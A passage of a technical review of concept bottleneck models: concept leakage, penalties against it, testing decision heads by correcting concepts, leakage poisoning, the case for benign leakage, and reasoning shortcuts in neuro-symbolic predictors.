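If the model picks black wings, it then gives a black bill a probability near 1. The head therefore receives a description of a crow or of a gull, never a mixture. The model captures the relationship between the concepts while keeping their values hard (0 or 1).

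Sinha and Zhang (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that hard values leak significantly more than soft ones, citing Mahinpei and colleagues, who in fact found the opposite. Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through a set of digit images, then used them to tell odd digits from even ones. Soft values always predicted the label better than hard ones. With enough random concepts, the soft models approached the 99% accuracy of a network that received every pixel.

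The survey's version cannot be right when the model itself rounds the values, because rounding a number cannot add information about the label.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that hard values of random concepts became better predictors as the number of concepts grew, and they concluded that leakage may always be a problem, whatever form the values take. This seems to conflict with Parisini and colleagues' view that hard values cannot leak, but the disagreement is partly about definitions. The experiment used the true hard values, which carried no information beyond their own concepts. They were still predictive because knowing which side of many random boundaries an image falls on helps to identify the digit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that meaningless concepts can predict a label than that hard values leak.

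Hard values can still leak in the stricter sense, through the pattern of their errors. In the earlier example of a concept that is independent of the label, the predictor might be right 90% of the time. If all its false positives occur when Y = 1 and all its false negatives occur when Y = 0, it will output yes for 60% of cases with Y = 1 and 40% of cases with Y = 0. A head that copies this prediction gets 60% of the labels right, although the true concept would give 50%.

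That is only about 0.03 bits per concept, but with 25 independent concepts of this kind, a head that takes a majority vote gets about 85% of the labels right. Hard values are therefore free of leakage only if they are correct or their errors are unrelated to the label. Joint training can make the errors depend on the label, and so can a predictor that guesses the species first. A builder can check for this by comparing the predictor's error rate across labels among images that share a true concept value.

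In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues try to keep soft concept values without the leakage. They use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with different units switched off at random, and report that the resulting soft predictions contain no leaked information.

### Penalising the extra information

The Minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues adds a penalty to the training loss to keep extra information out of the concept values. For each concept, the network computes a score μⱼ(x) from the image and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to get the value zⱼ. A second distribution, also with a standard deviation of 1, describes what zⱼ should look like given only the true concept. For yes-or-no concepts, its centre tⱼ is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.

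The penalty is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two distributions, which measures how much one differs from the other. The full training loss is

L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C(ĉⱼ, cⱼ) + γ Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ))

where β and γ set the weights of the concept loss and the penalty. Averaged over the data, each KL term is at least as large as I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information about the image that remains in the value once one knows the concept. Pushing the penalty down therefore also lowers the limit on leakage.

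For two normal distributions with the same spread, the KL divergence depends only on the distance between their centres:

KL = ½ (μⱼ(x) − tⱼ)²

In code, the penalty is the squared error between the score and +3 or −3. For a concept with several categories, the target is a list with 3 for the correct category and 0 for the others, so the builder does not have to split the concept into separate yes-or-no concepts.

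The noise matters as much as the penalty because it obscures tiny differences in score that the network could otherwise use to hide information. Suppose the network gave black-winged birds a score of 3.1 when Y = 1 and 2.9 when Y = 0. The penalty would be only 0.005, but the noise is so much larger than the gap that a head could guess the label correctly just 54% of the time. With scores of 5 and 1, it would be right about 98% of the time, but the penalty would be 2, or 400 times as high.

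### What the removals cost in accuracy

Almudévar and colleagues compared these designs on several datasets. In Shapes3D, the label is the object's shape and the concepts include its colour and size. The colours of the floor and the wall are unlisted but help predict the label. MPI3D is a similar synthetic dataset. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes. A language model generated its 64 listed concepts, and CLIP assigned them to the images. For the birds, the list covers twelve randomly chosen groups of attributes.

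Each cell below gives the percentage of uncertainty about the unlisted properties that the representation removes, followed by label accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
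| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

On the synthetic pictures, removing the leakage eliminated most of the label accuracy. This was expected, because colour and size reveal little about shape, so a model that labelled every picture correctly must have been using other information. Almudévar and colleagues make the same argument about the lower accuracies in general. Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds at the highest γ, so the lost label accuracy came mainly from information outside the concepts. Researchers disagree about whether to give up that accuracy, and some accept leakage that leaves the concepts correctable.

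The first number describes the representation before rounding, where the autoregressive model appears to leak as much as the ordinary CBM. However, the head receives only the rounded values, and the low label accuracy on the synthetic pictures shows that the extra information did not reach it. The information left in the representation is still a problem for someone who wants to interpret or reuse that representation.

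The Shapes3D result for low γ shows a limit of the measure. The concept values removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about floor and wall colour, yet label accuracy was still perfect. This is probably because the object's shape is visible in the picture, so the network can encode the label directly without encoding the colours that help to predict it. A builder who looked only at the 2.5% would conclude that the values contained almost no hidden information. Comparing label accuracy with the accuracy achievable from the true concepts reveals the problem.

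The penalty was less effective on photographs. At the highest γ, the score on CIFAR-10 fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy dropped by about three percentage points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all hidden information is difficult on datasets with so much variety. The penalty worked better on the bird dataset, where medium γ reduced the score by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. Scores on that dataset are small for every model, partly because the listed attributes already reveal much about the unlisted ones, so scores are not comparable between datasets.

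The penalty also removed information that didn't help with the task. In Shapes3D, an object's orientation doesn't help to predict its shape, but the ordinary CBM's representation still reduced uncertainty about the orientation by 20.6%. The Minimal CBM's representation reduced it by 0.0% at every γ. The ordinary CBM's result fits the earlier one with the digits, where the values also carried information that nobody had trained them to carry.

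Choosing γ is difficult in a real project because the unlisted properties have no annotations. Almudévar and colleagues suggest measures that need only the true concepts and the representation. One of them, the Oracle Information Score, measures whether the values for different concepts are more closely related than the true concepts are, so it is similar to inter-concept leakage. Across the five datasets they tested, its rank correlation with their leakage measure was between 0.66 and 0.90. A builder could raise γ until this score stops improving, and check at each step how much label accuracy is lost.

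## Correcting concepts by hand to test the decision head

Leakage scores measure what information the concept values contain, but not how the head uses it. A builder can test the head by replacing predicted concept values with true ones and checking whether the predicted labels improve. This test also gives some idea of how much a radiologist or birdwatcher could improve the labels by correcting the concept values.

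### How to run the test

The test needs images that the model has not trained on, with labels and true concept values.

1. Compute a label for every image from the predicted concepts, and record the accuracy.
2. Replace one group of related concepts with its true values in every image, leave the other predictions as they are, and compute the labels again.
3. Keep that replacement, add the next group, and continue until all the values are true.
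4. Plot accuracy against the number of groups replaced.

The tester has to correct related concepts together because some of them exclude each other. If the tester sets "black wing" to 1 but leaves the model's prediction for "red wing" at 0.9, the head receives a description of a bird with two wing colours. The 112 bird concepts form 28 groups of related concepts.

The order in which groups are corrected affects the shape of the curve but not its endpoints. For the knees, Koh and colleagues corrected each concept alone on a separate set of images, ranked the concepts by how much this helped, and used that ranking for every knee. For the birds, they used a random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird. Almudévar and colleagues also tried starting with the concepts the model was least sure of, which is closer to what a user could do.

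In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues add a reference line to the plot that shows how accurately one could predict the label from the corrected concepts alone. They estimate it by training a small network on true concept values, hiding about a quarter of them at random so that the network can handle any subset. A model below this line would do better if it ignored the image and used only the corrected concepts.

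### Rising, flat and falling curves

A rising curve means that some wrong labels came from wrong concepts and that the head makes good use of the right ones.

A flat curve can mean that the head relies on a side channel, that the predicted concepts are already nearly perfect, or that the concepts carry little information about the label. Almudévar and colleagues found that corrections hardly changed the results on their two synthetic datasets, where the concepts carry little such information. Before concluding that the head is at fault, a builder should check the concept accuracy and train a separate model on the true concepts to see how well they predict the label.

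A falling curve means the head does worse with true concept values than with predicted ones. This would happen in the constructed example of leakage, where the head predicts Y = 1 whenever the concept value is far from 0.5. The true values, 0 and 1, are both far from 0.5, so the head would predict Y = 1 for every image, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave models only a quarter of the bird concepts, or a tenth of the concepts in AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs. In these experiments, joint models whose heads received unbounded scores became less accurate as the researchers corrected more concepts.

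### Counting the errors

The curve shows only the net change in accuracy. To see which part caused which errors, the builder can compare the labels image by image. Suppose a model gets 150 of 1,000 images wrong with predicted concepts and 60 wrong with true concepts, including 40 that it gets wrong both times.

| | Right with true concepts | Wrong with true concepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with predicted concepts | 830 | 20 | 850 |
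| Wrong with predicted concepts | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

In 110 cases, the head predicts the right label when given the true concepts, so these errors come from perception. In 40 cases, it still predicts the wrong label, so either its rule is wrong or the concept list leaves out information needed to determine the label. The concept predictor may have made mistakes on those 40 images too, but correcting them would not have corrected the label.

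The other 20 labels were right only because the concepts were wrong. For example, if the head gives bone spurs too much weight, it may have graded a knee correctly only because the predictor missed a spur. Correcting that concept would make the grade too high. The curve's rise from 85% to 94% shows only the net gain of 90 images, not these 20 cases. They matter to a builder who plans to improve the concept predictor, because better concepts would turn them into errors.

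The count combines errors caused by a wrong rule with errors caused by a missing concept. To separate them, the builder can group images that have identical true concepts. If ten knees share the same readings, and seven are grade 2 and three are grade 3, any head that receives only those readings must get at least three wrong. Suppose these unavoidable errors add up to 45 of the 60 across all groups. A better head could then fix at most 15, and the rest would require new concepts or more consistent labels. With a long concept list, few images share every value, so this method will undercount the unavoidable errors.

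### Results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues simulated human corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the annotated ones. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error in the predicted grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others before any corrections but best once all ten concepts were corrected, because its decision head had been trained on true values.

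The control was a joint knee model trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, which gave the concept errors very little weight. Its predicted concept values were less accurate, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error in the predicted grade.

Corrections also helped less when the head was linear, even though the linear and three-layer heads did about equally well without corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. One possibility is that the grade depends on combinations of readings, which a linear head cannot represent. That weakness might not show until someone corrects the errors in the predicted concepts.

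"Concept Bottleneck Models" suggests that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, since most of the correct concept values came from a single radiologist rather than a consensus, but says that only a study with real users could show this.

Some of the improvement may also come from the zeros that Koh and colleagues filled in for participants who never reached grade 2. When the simulated corrector changes a predicted bone spur to zero for one of these participants, that zero comes from the participant's low grades rather than from a reading of the x-ray.

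On the bird data, accuracy rose substantially only after several groups of corrections. The independent model again benefited more than the sequential and joint ones. The joint model that passed scores to its head was the most accurate CBM before correction, but corrections did not improve it. They did improve the less accurate version, which passed probabilities instead.

Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the corrections came from the majority-vote list. Using that list assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

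It is also unclear how the researchers treated hidden body parts. The main text says they corrected a value only if the photograph showed the attribute, but the appendix says they set hidden attributes to 0. In the second case, the decision head would receive 0 for every wing colour if the bird's wings were hidden.

### Which number means "present"

When the head receives unbounded scores, Koh and colleagues correct a concept by setting its score to the 95th percentile if the concept is present and the 5th if it is absent. They call this choice ad hoc and suspect that it partly explains why the sequential and joint bird models responded less to corrections.

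The meaning of a percentile depends on how common the concept is. On average, about 10% of a bird concept's values are positive, so the 95th percentile is roughly a typical score for a bird that has the attribute. But some attributes occur in only 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. For these, the 95th percentile falls on the border between birds with and without the attribute, even if the predictor ranks every photograph correctly. A user who wants to mark such an attribute as certainly present therefore gives the head a borderline score.

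A builder could fix this by using a typical score from only the images that have the concept. Almudévar and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the right score is undefined when the score contains information beyond the concept. An ordinary CBM learns to predict the concept from the score but has no way to determine the score from the concept. In the constructed example, "present" corresponds to 0.9 when Y = 1 and to 0.7 when Y = 0. A person who knows only that the concept is present can't tell which score to use, and either one would indicate a label to the head.

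They also object to working backwards from the sigmoid. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of scores z for a given concept value c is

p(z|c) = p(c|z) p(z) / p(c)

It therefore depends on p(z), how often each score occurs, which the sigmoid does not take into account.

The Minimal CBM avoids the problem by training each score towards a fixed target for "present" or "absent". In experiments, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary CBMs, while the Minimal CBM usually responded better. The models hardly differed on the animal photographs, where none of them retained much extra information. This suggests that leakage causes the problem.

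A builder can also choose the numbers for "present" and "absent" in advance and train the head on them. "Present" then means whatever number the head learned to treat as present, even if the predictor's own scores contain other information.

### When the person correcting the model is wrong

When a person replaces every predicted concept value, the decision head receives her errors instead of the predictor's. Koh and colleagues' predictors disagreed with the majority-vote list on roughly 4 of the 112 bird concepts per photograph, while the crowdworkers' own annotations disagree with it on about 20. A head trained on the list would probably do worse if a typical crowdworker "corrected" every value, although some of her disagreements with the list would be accurate descriptions of an unusual bird.

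She should therefore override the model only where she is more reliable than it is. Even then, replacing the value outright can be a mistake. Suppose the model gives "black wing" a probability of 0.9, and a person who is right 80% of the time says that the wing is not black. If their errors are independent, the probability that it is black is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

The wing is still more likely to be black than not, but a standard intervention would set the value to 0. If the head accepts probabilities, the builder can have the software enter 0.69 instead.

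To find out how reliable the corrector needs to be, a builder can repeat the test with some of the true values flipped, flipping a larger share each time until corrections stop helping. Flipping values at random is probably too easy a test, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images as the model.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Corrections should be especially useful when an image differs from the training data, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by adding random black and white specks to photographs.

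Correcting every concept made ordinary CBMs as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because the head then receives the same 0s and 1s in both cases. The concept embedding model (CEM) remained much less accurate on the noisy photographs even with every concept corrected.

After a correction, a CEM's head receives a vector, c⁺ or c⁻, that is still computed from the image, so if noise distorts the vector, the distortion reaches the head. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*. The extra information that makes up for missing concepts on familiar images becomes harmful on unfamiliar ones, and correcting the concepts does not remove it.

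Their solution, MixCEM, splits each vector into a constant part and a part that depends on the image:

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p̂)) r⁺(x)

c̄⁺ is the same for every image, r⁺(x) depends on the image, and c⁻ has the same form. H(p̂) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. At a probability of 0.5 it equals 1, so the image-dependent part disappears. At 0.99 it is about 0.08, so 92% of that part remains. The model's concept predictions were less certain on noisy images, so the image-dependent part shrinks more on those images, which reduces the damage from noise.

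MixCEM is also trained with a loss that teaches the head to predict the label from the true concepts and the constant parts alone. On clean images, its accuracy was never more than about 1.5 percentage points below the CEM's. With a quarter of the bird concepts and noise in up to 5% of the pixel values, MixCEM identified the species in 29.7% of photographs without corrections, compared with 24.1% for the CEM. Both models scored about 74% on clean photographs.

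The advantage grew as more concepts were corrected. When the researchers shrank the images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM beat the CEM by up to about 20 percentage points. It was also the only model designed for incomplete concept sets that usually stayed near or above the reference line on noisy images.

MixCEM still depends on the network being uncertain when it should be. If the network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, most of the distorted part gets through. The researchers adjust the probabilities after training to make them more realistic, but they use ordinary images to do this. They also point out that MixCEM may not block the distortion when the expert cannot recognise the concept either.

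### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that builders should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. When the concept set is incomplete, the builder has to give up either some accuracy or the purity of the concept values, and Espinosa Zarlenga thinks few users would accept a large loss of accuracy.

The paper proposes a form of leakage that would let a model stay accurate and still respond to corrections. Split the representation of each concept i into the part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and the remainder, Rᵢ. Let R stand for all the remainders together, Ĉ₋ᵢ for the representations of the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ for their true values. The leakage is *benign* if it meets two conditions:

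sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

Suppose a knee x-ray shows a cyst, which is not on the concept list. Sufficiency means the remainders carry all the information the image adds to the ten listed concepts, including what the cyst indicates about the grade. Localization means that the information a bone spur adds to the other nine concepts is in the part that a correction changes. If the remainders also encoded the bone spur, that part would add nothing new, and the head could ignore a correction to it.

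To encourage this kind of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss on fully corrected concepts:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept predictor's output after every concept is replaced with its true value. In an ordinary CBM, using this loss amounts to training the head on true concepts, as in independent training. In a hybrid model, the unnamed numbers still come from the image, so the loss trains the concept predictor to encode in them what the true concepts lack. Adding this loss to a CEM increased training time by about 10%.

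The paper proves that minimising this loss leads to sufficiency. With the best possible head, the loss equals the uncertainty about the label that remains given the true concepts and the remainders:

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

Training cannot change H(Y|C), so it can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C). But the proof assumes that the corrected representation consists of the true concepts C plus a remainder R. It does not show that the head will read the concepts from the part of the representation that a correction changes.

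Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. Using the true concept value that a correction supplies should be simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. This hypothesis is plausible, but the paper supports it with experiments, not a proof.

### What the hybrid model achieved

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The hybrid model's head received those 22 values and 500 unnamed numbers. The experiment compared the hybrid model with an independent CBM, which served as the model with minimal leakage.

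| | Independent CBM | Hybrid with the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Overlap in top five weights with an independent CBM | 4.45 | 4.31 |

For the last row, Espinosa Zarlenga compared two linear heads at a time, listing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in each head and counting how many appeared on both lists. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.45 of the five inputs on average. The hybrid trained with the added loss shared almost as many with an independent CBM, compared with 2.01 without that loss. It also responded well to corrections, which the hybrid trained without the loss did not.

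Other results suggest that the loss works best when corrections leave the extra information in place. When trained with the loss on 9 of AwA2's 85 concepts, joint CBMs that passed probabilities to the head started out more accurate than independent ones. Their accuracy dropped at first as the tester corrected concepts, because each correction overwrote a number that also carried other useful information.

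SUN has 717 scene classes but only about 20 images per class, so a model could use the unnamed numbers to memorise the training images. To discourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained versions that randomly switched off 75% of those numbers.

An incomplete concept set also matters more than critics of leakage usually suggest. With all 112 bird concepts, correcting concepts improved every leaky model in the paper, although a CEM trained without random corrections improved very little.

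### Why a good curve does not prove separation

The overlap in weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because concept values lie between 0 and 1 but the unnamed numbers have no such limit. A concept value of 1 with a weight of 2 adds 2 to a species' score, while an unnamed number of 50 with a weight of 0.1 adds 5. The 500 unnamed numbers can also add up to a large contribution even if each one adds little.

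Given the two models' accuracies, the hybrid must have been right and the independent CBM wrong on at least 26% of the photographs. Since both predicted the concepts about equally well, the unnamed numbers probably account for most of that difference.

Another experiment in the paper raises a bigger problem for using the curve to judge separation. Espinosa Zarlenga took a network with no bottleneck and no concept loss, picked 22 units in its second-to-last layer, and trained the network with the loss on fully corrected concepts. Setting those units to the true concepts then raised its accuracy. MixCEM also remained highly responsive to corrections with the weight of its concept loss set to zero.

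The units' own values came to resemble the concepts, with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8%, which Espinosa Zarlenga takes as a sign of localization. But that is well below the hybrid's 93.7%, and the rest of the layer could still pass other information to the head. During training, the head had received true concepts in those 22 places and learned to use them. A rising curve therefore shows that the head responds to values a person enters, but not that the model's own values mean the same thing or that the head receives nothing else.

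True values also cannot reveal a conflict between the concepts and a side channel, because both agree with the image. A builder should therefore enter some false values. If she sets "bone spur" to 0 on a knee that has a spur, a separate head would compute the grade for a knee without one. A hybrid model might keep the old grade because its side channel still encodes the spur. The paper defines a model as correctable if its label is the one an expert would give for those concepts. False values test this more directly than a rise in accuracy does.

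A researcher can also take two images with the same true concepts and swap the values that don't correspond to named concepts. If many predicted labels change, the decision head is using those values to determine the label.

### Accuracy or separation

Espinosa Zarlenga's best reply is that purity does not fix an incomplete concept list. If the list lacks something the label depends on, no explanation based on it can be complete. The independent CBM gives the same kind of partial explanation as the hybrid but gets more than half of the species wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga also asks critics to name a measurement that would show that leakage makes a model less interpretable, since the usual measurements did not show this.

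Critics can reply that the hybrid makes the remaining errors harder to trace. In an ordinary CBM, the head receives no predicted values once every concept is corrected, so any remaining error must come from the head or the concept list. The hybrid's head still receives 500 numbers computed from the image, so the 40 errors in the constructed example could also come from perception. The builder would lose one of the main benefits of dividing the model.

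They can also point to leakage poisoning. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the safety concerns as legitimate but treats the most important of them, learning from spurious correlations, as a general weakness of neural networks. That reply does not explain the noise experiments. Noise reduced the accuracy of every kind of model, but ordinary CBMs recovered after full correction and CEMs did not, so the lasting damage came from the extra path to the head.

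If a builder has an incomplete concept set and wants accurate labels that experts can improve, the evidence favours benign leakage, at least on images like those in training. Benign leakage is a poor choice if she needs to know which part of the model caused an error, or to rely on corrections when the images change. Annotating the missing concepts would reduce the conflict between these goals, if she can identify those concepts and afford to annotate them.

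## When concepts are not labelled: right answers from wrong concepts

Nearly all the tests and repairs described so far rely on concept annotations. Without annotations, a builder who knows how the concepts determine the label can still train a neuro-symbolic predictor on labels alone. According to Marconato and colleagues, most such predictors learn this way. However, the network may learn concepts that give the right label for every training image but do not match their names.

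### How DeepProbLog combines a network with a rule

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic. The network outputs probabilities for the concepts, and the program does not round them. It goes through every combination of concept values, keeps the ones that imply a given label, and adds up their probabilities:

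P(y|x) = Σ P(c|x), summed over all combinations c that imply y

In the earlier example, a car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. For one image, the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian", and the program treats the two as independent.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.18 | Stop |
| Yes | No | 0.72 | Stop |
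| No | Yes | 0.02 | Stop |
| No | No | 0.08 | Go |

The first three rows add up to 0.92, so the model stops. If the rule forbids a label for a combination, that combination cannot count towards the label.

Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct label. If that label is "stop", raising the red-light probability by 0.01 adds 0.008 to that label's probability, while raising the pedestrian probability by 0.01 adds only 0.001. Training therefore mostly strengthens the concept that the network already rates as more likely, which is the wrong one if the image shows a pedestrian and no red light.

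The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of concepts. In one task below, each object has 96 possible descriptions, so four objects have about 85 million combinations. DeepProbLog first compiles the rule into a compact circuit that computes the same sum with less computation.

### Pedestrians and red lights

Suppose the network learns to output "red light" whenever it detects a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops exactly when it should. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, a solution that gives the right labels under a fixed rule even though its concepts do not match their names.

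More data would not help, because this network would fit the training set as well as a correct network would, even if the set contained every combination of pedestrians and lights and had no wrong labels.

The error shows when the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the same network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian". The rule is right and the program applies it correctly, but because of these outputs it sends the ambulance toward the pedestrian.

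A shortcut does no harm to someone who only wants accurate labels under the old rule, but it misleads anyone who reads the concepts. The car's explanation for stopping would cite a red light on a road that has none. If an engineer used formal methods to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, the proof would apply to whatever the network classifies as a pedestrian, not necessarily to real pedestrians.

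Switching to a different kind of neuro-symbolic predictor does not remove the problem either. Some predictors use fuzzy logic instead of probabilities, some turn the rule into a penalty during training, and some work backwards from the label to find concepts that would explain it. They treat uncertain concepts differently, but they all match the rule when the concepts are certain. Every shortcut in which the concepts are predicted with certainty therefore works equally well in all of them.

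### Counting shortcuts in a parity task

Even a very simple rule can allow many shortcuts. For example, a network might take two handwritten digits and predict whether their sum is odd. The concepts are the two digits, but each training pair is labelled only "odd" or "even".

Suppose the only digits are 0 to 3 and one shared network processes each digit separately. Let h(d) be the digit that the network outputs when the input is a d. The labels are all correct if, for every pair a and b, h(a) + h(b) is odd exactly when a + b is odd.

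If h flipped the parity of one digit and kept the parity of another, the parity of their sum would be wrong. So h must either keep every digit's parity or flip every digit's parity. In both cases each digit has two possible outputs, which gives 2⁴ = 16 maps that keep parity and 16 that flip it. Only one of these 32 maps is correct, and the other 31 are shortcuts. One shortcut outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3.

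With all ten digits, each digit has five possible outputs, and the number of maps that fit is 2 × 5¹⁰, or about 19.5 million.

Bortolotti and colleagues report in their main text 64 shortcuts for a small version of this task when the rule is fixed, and about 100,000 when the model has to learn the rule as well. Their appendix gives 63 and about 111,000. The text describes the digits as 0 to 4, but the counts match four digits, 0 to 3. The 63 also fits the calculation above if the model can report the two digits in the wrong order, which leaves the sum unchanged. That doubles the 32 maps to 64, and one of those is the intended map, so 63 are shortcuts.

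Bortolotti and colleagues list the other conditions in the appendix. The model processes the two digits separately, since otherwise all the counts would be larger. For the hardest cases, they estimated the count with software. They count only *deterministic* shortcuts, in which the network always outputs the same concepts for the same true digits.

### When the model also learns the rule

In an ordinary CBM trained without concept labels, the head learns its rule from the same data as the concept predictor. A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a solution that fits the training labels even though the concepts, the rule or both are wrong.

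Most of the jump from 63 to 111,000 comes from one kind of shortcut. Suppose the network outputs 0 for both even digits and 1 for both odd ones. The head then receives only four of the 16 possible pairs of digits. It must get those four right, but its answers for the other 12 pairs can be anything, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 different rules. There are 12 ways to choose the two outputs and two orders for the digits, so this kind of shortcut accounts for 98,304 of the total.

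Most of these solutions behave identically, because they differ only on pairs that the network never outputs. When Bortolotti and colleagues treat such rules as the same, their estimate falls to about 127 (an exact count by hand gives 120). Learning the rule then roughly doubles the number of shortcuts instead of multiplying it by more than a thousand. The gap widens with more digits. For eight digits, the appendix lists about 260,000 shortcuts with a fixed rule and 4.2 million with a learned one, using the same stricter count.

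The unused rules still matter to anyone replacing the concept predictor. A better predictor would output all four digits, and the head's answers for the unfamiliar pairs would be arbitrary.

### When labels are enough

When the head's rule is learned, we cannot require every concept to match its intended name. If the network outputs 3 for every 0 and 0 for every 3, and the rule makes up for the swap, the swap does no harm. A person could compare the outputs with a few annotated images and rename them.

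Bortolotti and colleagues define what remains acceptable. Let c stand for the true concepts of an input and α(c) for the concepts that the predictor outputs for such inputs. Let β be the head's rule and β* the true rule. The model has the *intended semantics* if

α(c) = ψ(π(c))

β(ĉ) = β*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(ĉ)))

Here π may reorder the concepts, and ψ may rename each concept's values, as long as no two values get the same name. In the second line, the head undoes the renaming and reordering and then applies the true rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is any model that fits the training labels as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics.

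Their main theorem says when such shortcuts cannot occur. It has three assumptions:

- The input determines the true concepts. A digit so badly written that it could be a 1 or a 7 would violate this.
- The true concepts determine the label, y = β*(c).
- The head is *extreme*, meaning that it gains nothing when the predictor hedges between concept combinations with different labels.

To write the third assumption in symbols, let a and b be two combinations for which the head predicts different labels. If the predictor gives a the probability λ and b the probability 1 − λ, with λ strictly between 0 and 1, then

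max P(y | λa + (1−λ)b) < max( max P(y|a), max P(y|b) )

where each inner maximum runs over the labels y. DeepProbLog satisfies this. If its network hedges between "0 and 1" and "0 and 2" in an addition task, part of the probability goes to a sum of 1 and part to a sum of 2, so neither label reaches a probability of 1. A linear head satisfies the assumption only under extra conditions on its weights. (Bortolotti and colleagues print ≤ in the assumption itself, but their proof needs the strict version, which Marconato and colleagues use.)

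Now count the deterministic solutions that fit the training data and subtract those with the intended semantics:

number of pairs (α, β) with β(α(c)) = β*(c) for every c in the training data − number of intended pairs

If the result is zero, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics. The idea of the proof is that, when no deterministic shortcut exists, every unintended map gives a wrong label for some combination in the training data. A predictor that mixes in such a map must put some probability on that wrong label, which worsens the fit when the head is extreme.

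Adding two digits meets the condition if one shared network processes each digit separately. If the network gave 2 and 5 the same name, the head would receive the same values for 2 + 1 and 5 + 1, so it could not return both 3 and 6. All ten digits therefore need different names, and the training sums determine the head's answer for every pair. If the rule is fixed, pairs of equal digits are enough, because 2h(d) = 2d implies h(d) = d.

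Both arguments depend on a shared network that reads each digit separately and on training data that cover the pairs. A network that saw the two digits together could output "0 and 5" for an image of 2 and 3, since the sum is the same. If the only training examples were 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, even a shared network could output 3 for every 4 and 6 for every 5.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data, a network that can learn any map, and a perfect fit. Marconato and colleagues describe a related result for fixed rules that allows a small error. If each image has k objects, the concept error is at most roughly the k-th root of the label error, up to a constant. For two digits, a label error of 1% could come with a concept error of around 10%.

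### What the models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on both tasks with all ten digits and no concept labels. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are at most 1. Before scoring the concepts, they matched the learned names to the true digits as well as they could, so that models weren't penalized just for naming the digits differently. They scored the learned rules by giving the decision head the true digits.

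| Model | Addition: labels | Addition: concepts | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, true rule given | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Self-explainable network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The last three models learned the rule themselves. Deep Symbolic Learning stores it as a table with an answer for each pair of digits. The self-explainable network computes new concept weights for every input.

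On addition, the models predicted both concepts and labels accurately. On parity, DeepProbLog got nearly every label right but fewer than half of the digits, even though it had the true rule. The learned rules did about as well as guessing when given the true digits.

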